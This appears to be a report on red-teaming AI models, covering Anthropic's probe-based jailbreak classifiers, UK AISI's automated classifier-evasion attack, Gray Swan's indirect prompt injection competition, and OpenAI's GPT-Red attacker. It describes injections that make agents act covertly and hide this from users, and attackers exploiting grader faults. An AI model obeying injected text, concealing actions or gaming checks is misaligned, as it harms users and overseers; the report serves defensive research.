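Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, because the larger one checks every exchange it flags.

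The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, the same kind of tool that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. The probe reads internal activity that Claude has already computed to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with an open model from Google. A probe on all 46 of its layers needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

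Training the probe was harder because each training example has one label for the entire exchange. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, so a probe that learned to label every token in them harmful would flag ordinary introductions. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer, and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red teaming, each change helped, and the two together worked best.

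When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

### How people tested the new versions

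Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. As before, a language model graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions. This partly answers Willison's objection, since an attack no longer has to be universal to count. Participants also reported how long each attack took to develop.

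| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Cost relative to older pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

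Four of the 13 attacks on the older pair succeeded on all eight questions, as did one of the two attacks on the exchange classifier. Nobody achieved this against the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final version if it guards Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, to 0.05%, but the comparison is with the 0.38 points of the first published system, which had a different constitution. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final version ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is an average over all users, so people who work in biology or chemistry probably meet more refusals. In the researchers'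 tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were as vulnerable as the two older designs, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer designs gives stronger evidence: testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the two older designs.

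The conditions also changed between tests. For the two-stage and final versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and paid less for narrow attacks. These changes should have produced more universal jailbreaks and perhaps fewer narrow ones. The systems guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them.

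### Why people did the testing, and what their hours are worth

Automated attacks supplied training examples and the 10,000 jailbreaks used to test the first system, and some bounty participants used other language models to help develop their attacks. Cunningham and colleagues still regard regular human red teaming as essential, because developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up with a defence that works only against those tests. Human attackers look for a system's weakest parts, which in the private bounty included the grader and a programming error.

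Few automated attacks were suited to testing the classifiers, because a user of Claude sees only whether the system blocked a message, and most attack programs need more feedback than that.

The 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak give only a rough lower limit on the effort needed to find one. Suppose that people find such jailbreaks at random and at a constant average rate. If that rate were one in 579 hours, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736. On this assumption, a universal jailbreak is unlikely to take much less than 580 hours of typical effort, but the test gives no reason to believe that one takes 5,000.

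The assumption is also doubtful. In the public challenge, participants failed for five days and then succeeded four times in two days, probably because they had learned from their attempts and had more reason to continue once there was a prize. Different people's hours also can't be added up as if they were the same. A hundred people who each spend 17 hours will repeat many of the same early attempts, and may never find what one expert would find in the third week. With the two-stage system, for example, no bounty participant got all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model gives, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

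Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent on the private bounty from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they warn that the self-reports may make it too high. The prize money came to about $20 per estimated hour, which may not have kept the most skilled people working for long.

Another measure is how long a successful attack took to develop. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in the final version reported spending 30 hours on it, but this figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The four universal jailbreaks of the older pair of classifiers took 27 hours on average, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100. The increase is encouraging, although a single attack could have taken 100 hours for many reasons.

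### An automated attack on the classifiers

In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the redesign, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that requires no feedback except whether the classifier blocked a message. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against its classifiers, and that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

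Against Anthropic's system, the attack raised the average score on harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with further prompting. It cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as all the red-teamers combined sent to the final version of the classifiers.

The low price does not include most of the work. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help, though the institute withheld some details. The automated method also dealt only with the classifier and relied on a simple jailbreak that a person had found to get past the model's own refusals.

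The attack is easy to notice because it takes hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which are blocked. OpenAI had exempted UK AISI's accounts from bans for its test, and the institute thinks the company would probably have banned ordinary accounts. The institute therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a better classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough. It says Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack.

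In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own researchers later ran the attack against the deployed classifiers for three Claude models, using 25 harmful questions about biology. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks got past the classifier. The researchers judged each exchange separately, so the test did not measure defences that look for patterns across an account's traffic.

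Zhu and colleagues also re-examined whether jailbreaks make a model less useful. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and measured how well each model answered science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%, partly because stronger models are better at reading disguised text. UK AISI's attack reduced that model's performance by just 2%. The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and reached 40% in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such losses when they argue that a model is safe.

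### Claude Fable 5 and narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers against cybersecurity misuse. Cybersecurity is harder to screen than weapons because searching for software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to SC Media, a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours had produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal jailbreak.

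A narrow jailbreak nevertheless led to the model's suspension. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding did not justify a recall. The company later reported that weaker models, including some of its own, could find the same vulnerabilities.

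Anthropic still trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine programming. The figure does not cover variations on that technique. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

The same month, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the classifiers work separately from the model, so bypassing the model's refusals does not disable them. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

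Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Anthropic proposes to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many tasks they work on (their universality), how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 however many tasks it works on, and a narrow one can receive a higher rating if it reveals a serious flaw in widely used software.

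Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal one for Fable 5. It hopes to make such a jailbreak expensive to develop and quick to detect. For this purpose it keeps customers' data for 30 days, and it says this requirement has damaged its relations with some customers.

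## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: what a crowd of human attackers finds

Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a public website where people compete for prizes by attacking models from many companies. In late 2025 it held a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

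An earlier Gray Swan competition had suggested that agents were especially weak against indirect injection. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, using both direct and indirect attacks. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports average success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Both rates are above 3.4%, probably because they count successes per user session rather than per attempt. Participants chose which kind of attack to use, so some of the gap between the two rates may reflect who chose each kind and in which scenarios.

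### A harmful action and an innocent answer

Each scenario in the later competition starts with an agent partway through an ordinary task. A prepared conversation contains the user's request, the agent's steps so far and a piece of outside content, part of which the attacker writes. The agent then has one turn, in which it can use several tools before giving its final answer. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message and wants the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

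Eighteen scenarios involve agents with tools for tasks such as shopping, healthcare and finance. Another 15 involve coding agents, and eight involve agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The harmful action always resembles the agent's current work. For example, a coding agent that is fixing a bug might add a backdoor to the program.

An attack has two goals: the agent must carry out the harmful action, and its final answer must not reveal that it did. Dziemian and colleagues added the second goal because users tend to read only the final answer. Most products also show a record of the agent's actions, but it is often too long and complex to check.

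Two judges decide whether an attack has succeeded. The tool judge is a program that compares the agent's actions with the target action. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the agent showed any awareness of the injection. The researchers set the threshold on each criterion at 7 based on experience with earlier competitions, and did not tune it on the new data. Two of the 41 scenarios use only the prompt judge, and seven use only the tool judge, so an attack in those seven can succeed without being concealed.

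The second goal lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer satisfied the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's answer satisfied the judge in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Its overall rate was 0.5%, so it probably took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If an agent sends a private file to a stranger, the stranger still has the file even if the user finds out and can react. The rate of harmful actions, whether or not the answer satisfied the judge, is the relevant measure of how often injections take control of an agent.

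### What the attackers knew

Participants could read the whole prepared conversation. They knew the exact action the agent had to take and could see which tools it had already used, but not the tools' full descriptions. They could also send queries before submitting an attack to the judges. They made 67,634 submissions, which puts the overall success rate at 12.8% per submission, compared with 3.2% per attempt.

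A real attacker would have to guess much of this information or find it separately, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The attackers' knowledge supports that description, but the rates also include beginners' attempts and failed experiments. A skilled person with the same information could well do better than the average.

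Other conditions also differed from normal use. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, and most of the models ran without reasoning. Reasoning may have made Kimi K2, the only model the researchers compared in both settings, more resistant to attacks. When they later replayed successful attacks against it, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without.

### How 0.5% of attempts broke a third of the scenarios

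Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 (0.5% of 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of 19,600). These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot round. Human attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13 (35.1%). A buyer who saw only the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 would probably underestimate the share of scenarios in which people had broken it.

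Successes clustered in some scenarios, so the number of scenarios broken can't be worked out from the success rate per attempt alone. A rate of 0.5% over 12,000 attempts means about 60 successes. If people had spread their attempts evenly across the 37 scenarios, each would have received about 324. If each attempt had also had an independent 0.5% chance of success, each scenario would have had about an 80% chance of being broken, and attackers would have broken about 30. They broke only 13.

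The error grows with the number of attempts. The table compares two simple models with the same average success rate. In the first, every scenario is equally easy to break. In the second, 13 scenarios have a success rate of 1.4% per attempt and the other 24 can't be broken.

| Attempts on each scenario | Share broken if all are equally weak | Share broken if only 13 are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
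| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 39% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 35% |

The second model understates the risk in the 24 unbroken scenarios. If each attempt had a 0.9% chance of success, a scenario would still survive 324 attempts about 5% of the time. People also didn't spread their attempts evenly, so some of these scenarios may have survived because few people tried them. The true values probably lie between those in the two columns.

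Dziemian (2026) argues in a blog post on the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies to deliberate attacks by people who knew the agent's task in detail, and most emails are not attacks. To estimate successful attacks per day, a company would also need to know how many attacks its agents receive, which the competition did not measure.

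Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's success on hard science questions and its resistance to attack (a correlation of −0.31, not statistically significant with so few models). The developer seemed to matter more. All three Claude models had attack success rates of 1.3% or less, and the more capable ones did better. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer and 2.5% against coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real work, while a language model simulated some of the tools in other scenarios. The researchers suspect that the models did better on coding because the transcripts looked more like their safety training.

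### Fifty people and one very successful text

The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The 50 participants with the most successes also accounted for about 88% of all successes. If these were mostly the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and found more because they tried more, though some may have been better attackers who chose harder targets. Anthropic's 2022 crowd-work study was similarly lopsided.

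Gray Swan's general rules in 2025 barred scripts and bots and required participants to write every attack by hand, so these were officially human attacks. The prize money works out at less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of building the scenarios and running the models, and the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing.

A large crowd is more likely to include somebody with an unusually good idea. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks made models treat outside text as privileged instructions from the system, which is the kind of role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Three of the other four groups also had a single author.

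The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This result also fits the evidence on role confusion, but the lead over other strategies is small, and one participant who used a strategy many times could have changed its rate. The result also may not apply to models that reason, because most of the models ran without reasoning.

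Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. Dziemian takes this to mean that more effort always produced more breaks. But people may not have kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could change a few words in a successful text and have it counted again. For some models, successes began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective text and people then reused it. In an automated attacker, such reuse would count as mode collapse. It limits a crowd less, because other people are still trying their own ideas.

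### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had broken one model would also break others. They replayed 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, against the 13 original models and two more.

The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2025 and also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

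Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to break a robust model exploits a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, while simple tricks also work on weaker models. There are at least two other possible explanations. The attacks on Opus 4.5 come only from the scenarios in which it failed, and these may be the easiest to attack in any model. Participants could also develop an attack on a weak model and then try it on a stronger one, so the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may already have worked on other models. The researchers acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated the transfer rates. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that broke weak ones will learn very little.

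Across all 2,679 attacks, the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. These averages depend heavily on which models the attacks had first succeeded against. That was Gemini 2.5 Pro for 344 of them and Opus 4.5 for only 44. The researchers also tested each model on the attacks that had already succeeded against it. The 2.5% for Opus 4.5 represents about 67 successes. At least half of the attacks on Claude models worked again when repeated, so about a third of the 67 probably came from the 44 that had already beaten Opus 4.5.

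Many attacks failed when they were rerun, even on the model they had originally broken. The organisers ran each attack only once during the competition, because running 272,000 attempts several times would have been impractical. Some of the recorded successes were therefore lucky, and some failures might have succeeded on another try.

The replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage, because it was not in the competition and nobody had adapted an attack to it.

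### Who received the attacks

Publishing all the attacks would have helped criminals as well as developers, so Gray Swan limited who received them. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on the open models, to train defences. Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. The public received the scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any closed model. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set of 2,679 attacks.

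Under this arrangement, Google does not receive the attacks that broke Opus 4.5, although they also work well on Gemini. Withholding them keeps part of the test unseen, so a company cannot simply train its model to pass.

The protection is only partial. By the published counts, 337 of the 2,679 attacks came from Claude models and 957 from open models, so Anthropic was entitled to data covering almost half of the test. A later Claude model that did well on the test might have learned to resist attacks in general or only these ones.

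Anthropic, whose models did best, had also proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Gray Swan hid the models' names behind random labels that differed for each participant, so participants could not easily favour or target a company. Anthropic could still have influenced the choice of scenarios, although OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and UK AISI worked on those too.

CAISI, a US government body, helped plan the analysis and will use the attacks to improve its own security tests and advise on future competitions, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI values competitions because models increasingly resist known static attacks.

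Gray Swan also trains an automated red-teamer, called Shade, partly on attack techniques from the Arena. Reflection, an AI company, hired Gray Swan to test its first open model with Shade, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The result, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), was much like the one for Opus 4.5. Individual injections rarely worked, but persistent search succeeded in most scenarios. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reused scenarios from the competition to compare GPT-Red with people.

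### New rounds for ageing tests

A collection of successful attacks becomes less useful as models improve. Zou and colleagues turned the 2025 challenge into a private benchmark of 4,700 attacks. At the time, most of the 19 models they tested failed in nearly every scenario within ten queries. By 2026, Claude models resisted almost all of these attacks, and Anthropic replaced the benchmark with one based on indirect injections. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI.

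*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on this benchmark. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
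| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Successes cluster here too, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the calculation gives almost twice the measured rate. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, but it was measured on a static test. Schneier, a security expert, thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

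Gray Swan tries to keep its tests current by holding competitions with new scenarios and models. Reflection lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the 2025 amount, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as sponsors.

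The new competition is closer to normal use. Participants attack agents running in the software that companies deploy. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena now has its safeguards switched on. A success rate from this round would therefore not be directly comparable with the 2025 figures. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards, and participants in those must pass vetting and sign non-disclosure agreements.

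Finding enough capable attackers has become harder. When the Arena opened in September 2024, participants could break some open models within minutes, and clever ones could usually jailbreak the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to set up a website or plant an image on a forum. Fredrikson said fewer people are both able and willing to do this, and that the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it engaged. The relaunched site has permanent exercises for beginners and training certificates, and its best participants can be invited to test real products.

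## GPT-Red: a model trained to attack, compared with people

Capable human attackers are becoming harder to find, and OpenAI has trained a model to do similar work. GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, writes prompt injections, tries them on other models and revises them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios copied from the Arena, compared with 13% for people. But the two percentages probably measure different things, and GPT-Red's training accounts for only part of the gap.

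### Varied attacks that also work

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their attacker effective but repetitive. A model that is simply asked to write attacks produces varied ones, but they rarely work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get both variety and effectiveness by first collecting a large number of goals, then training an attacker to achieve them.

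For indirect prompt injection, a language model invented goals that were harmless and unrelated to the user's request, such as making the defender model urge people to exercise every day. For jailbreaks, the researchers took goals from an existing dataset of requests by human red-teamers. Most of those requests no longer worked as written, but they covered many kinds of harm.

Each goal had its own yes-or-no question, such as whether the text urged daily exercise. A judge model read the defender's response and answered the question, and the attacker's reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "yes". For jailbreaks, this made up half of the reward, and a general classifier for harmful content supplied the other half. Perez and colleagues had used one classifier for every attack, which is enough when the only goal is to elicit offensive language but can't score injections with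 hundreds of different goals.

Even with varied goals, the attacker tended to use a small set of tactics. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it write several attacks in a row, and rewarded it both for the success of each attack and for how much that attack differed from the previous ones. They measured the difference in style and tactics, so changing only the subject would earn little reward. They report that the attacks were highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier automated methods.

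OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes people as a source of varied problems and attacks, and automation as a way to produce more of them rather than a replacement for people. By December 2025, OpenAI was also using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its web browser, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

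### Reasoning models as attackers

Some models can attack without any special training. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four ordinary reasoning models that were told to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The attackers planned and wrote their messages without human help. They tried to get answers to 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and weapons. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, which meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

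Overall, 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%) succeeded. A request counted as a success if any reply, out of up to 360 across the 36 pairings of attacker and target, received a top score. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.9%, largely because it tended to reveal its strategy to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.9%.

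When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of them. This suggests the conversations helped. But they also gave each target up to 40 chances to fail on every request, so repetition may explain part of the increase.

### An attacker and defenders that learn together

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. They call this the largest published training run of its kind for safety.

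A round of training has six steps:

1. The training system chooses a defender model, a task such as researching a question on the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example to make the defender leak private data or delete a directory. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text at the place it may change.
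3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, studies the results and revises its text. It then submits one final attack, and the system discards the practice attempts.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules.
5. The system inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.

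Reinforcement learning then updates both models. The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could resist every attack by ignoring all outside content, which would make it useless as an agent.

Wallace and colleagues studied this process in smaller experiments with direct prompt injections. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker made simple attempts to override the defender's instructions early in training and used more elaborate attacks later. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones. This suggests that the attacker was not just learning tricks that worked only on its latest opponent.

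### Why invalid attacks earn nothing

GPT-Red is allowed to change only a single tool result or a few unprotected files, because real attackers also have limited access. A criminal may control a web page, for example, but not the search tool that retrieves it. If GPT-Red earned a reward for any success, it could learn to alter parts of the system that no outsider could reach, and those attacks would not show how the system would fare against real attackers. Some tasks also limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. Programs and judge models check these rules, and an invalid attack earns a reward of zero.

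Jailbreaks need additional rules. For example, the checks reject a request that only asks the defender to translate forbidden information the user has already supplied, because the answer would give the user nothing new. They also reject conversations that no real user would write.

Attackers still found faults in the scoring. In one published example, the defender had instructions not to use emoji or other symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checking program treated Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so it would count a reasonable answer as a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities. They looked at examples to confirm that their checks worked well, but they do not report how often the checks failed. A count of GPT-Red's successes could therefore include some that came from faults in the test rather than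 weaknesses in the defender.

### Many defenders to prevent mode collapse

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This mode collapse was more likely when only the attacker learned, and the attacker then worked mainly against that defender. Beutel and colleagues had dealt with mode collapse by rewarding variety directly. Wallace and colleagues instead trained GPT-Red against many defenders, some highly resistant to different types of attack, so that no single kind of attack would work on all of them.

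To see whether this helped, they trained an early version against nine defenders that did not learn during the experiment. They then took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many models share weaknesses, so some attacks worked on several defenders, but others did not. The researchers concluded that the attacker had learned to probe each defender and adapt to its weaknesses.

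That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment tests variety only indirectly. Many successful attacks in the Arena failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model, so some attacks may have failed on other defenders by chance. An attacker could also adapt its wording to each of the nine models while using only a few basic ideas.

### What the 84% and the 13% count

For the comparison with people, OpenAI made its own copy of the Arena's scenarios and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red had apparently not trained against GPT-5.1 either, although it had trained against closely related models.

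OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. Wallace and colleagues call this measure an average attack success rate in their paper. Elsewhere in it, they use "attack success rate" both for the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded and for the average over all attempts.

The distinction may matter little for GPT-Red, which submits one final attack after practising, but it matters a great deal for people, because the 13% cannot be the share of scenarios that the crowd broke. Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and 109 of these attacks had broken GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108 attacks, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios.

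Thirteen scenarios would be 35% of the 37 in the main competition. The true share is probably higher, because Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 only for the second main round. If half of the scenarios were in that round, the crowd broke at least 70% of those in which it could attack GPT-5.1.

The 13% is also too high to be the share of all human attempts that succeeded. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, failed in only 8.5% of attempts. OpenAI may have counted only the attacks that people submitted to the judges after practising. Across all models, 12.8% of those submissions succeeded, though the match could be a coincidence.

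Another possibility is that OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 by replaying the Arena's collection of human attacks. This would fit Wallace and colleagues' statement that they removed the human-written attack from each test case and had a model write a new one. Most of the human attacks would then have been aimed at other models, since only 109 of the 2,679 in the collection came from people who had broken GPT-5.1. However, the announcement describes people attacking GPT-5.1 themselves.

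On either reading, OpenAI compared the attack GPT-Red chose, after practising, to an average human attack rather than to what the crowd achieved together. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against using such different measurements to judge which attack method is better.

### Tries, time and feedback

The conditions differed in other ways too:

| | People in the Arena | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 464 people, from beginners to experts | One trained model |
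| Practice before a final attack | Allowed; about four attempts per submission | Allowed |
| Feedback | The agent's response, then the judges' verdict | The agent's actions and response; in training, often token probabilities and judges' comments as well |
| Defender | GPT-5.1 without reasoning | GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's copy of the scenarios |

In its announcement, OpenAI does not say how many queries GPT-Red made or how long it worked. Both affect how to interpret the 84%, because Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red kept improving on these scenarios when it had more computing power for its attacks.

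Counting practice attempts can also greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose an attacker fails 20 practice attempts on each of 100 scenarios, then makes one final attempt on each and succeeds in 84. Its success rate is 84% if only final attempts count, but 4% if all 2,100 attempts do.

People also had less opportunity to study GPT-5.1 than the other models. It was added to the competition late and received the fewest attempts, perhaps too few for someone to find an especially effective attack text.

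OpenAI used a high level of reasoning when it later compared the robustness of its models. If it also did so when it tested GPT-Red, then GPT-Red probably faced a more resistant version of GPT-5.1 than people did.

### Separating query access from training

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, on the Arena scenarios. When it wrote a single attack without trying it on the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people. Query access made it much more successful, even without special training as an attacker. GPT-Red, which had both query access and the training, did best.

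Only GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 with query access can be credited to training, so the 71-point gap between GPT-Red and people overstates the effect of training. GPT-Red tended to make more calls to the defender when it could, but that does not fully explain its lead over GPT-5.5, because it also succeeded more often after the same number of calls.

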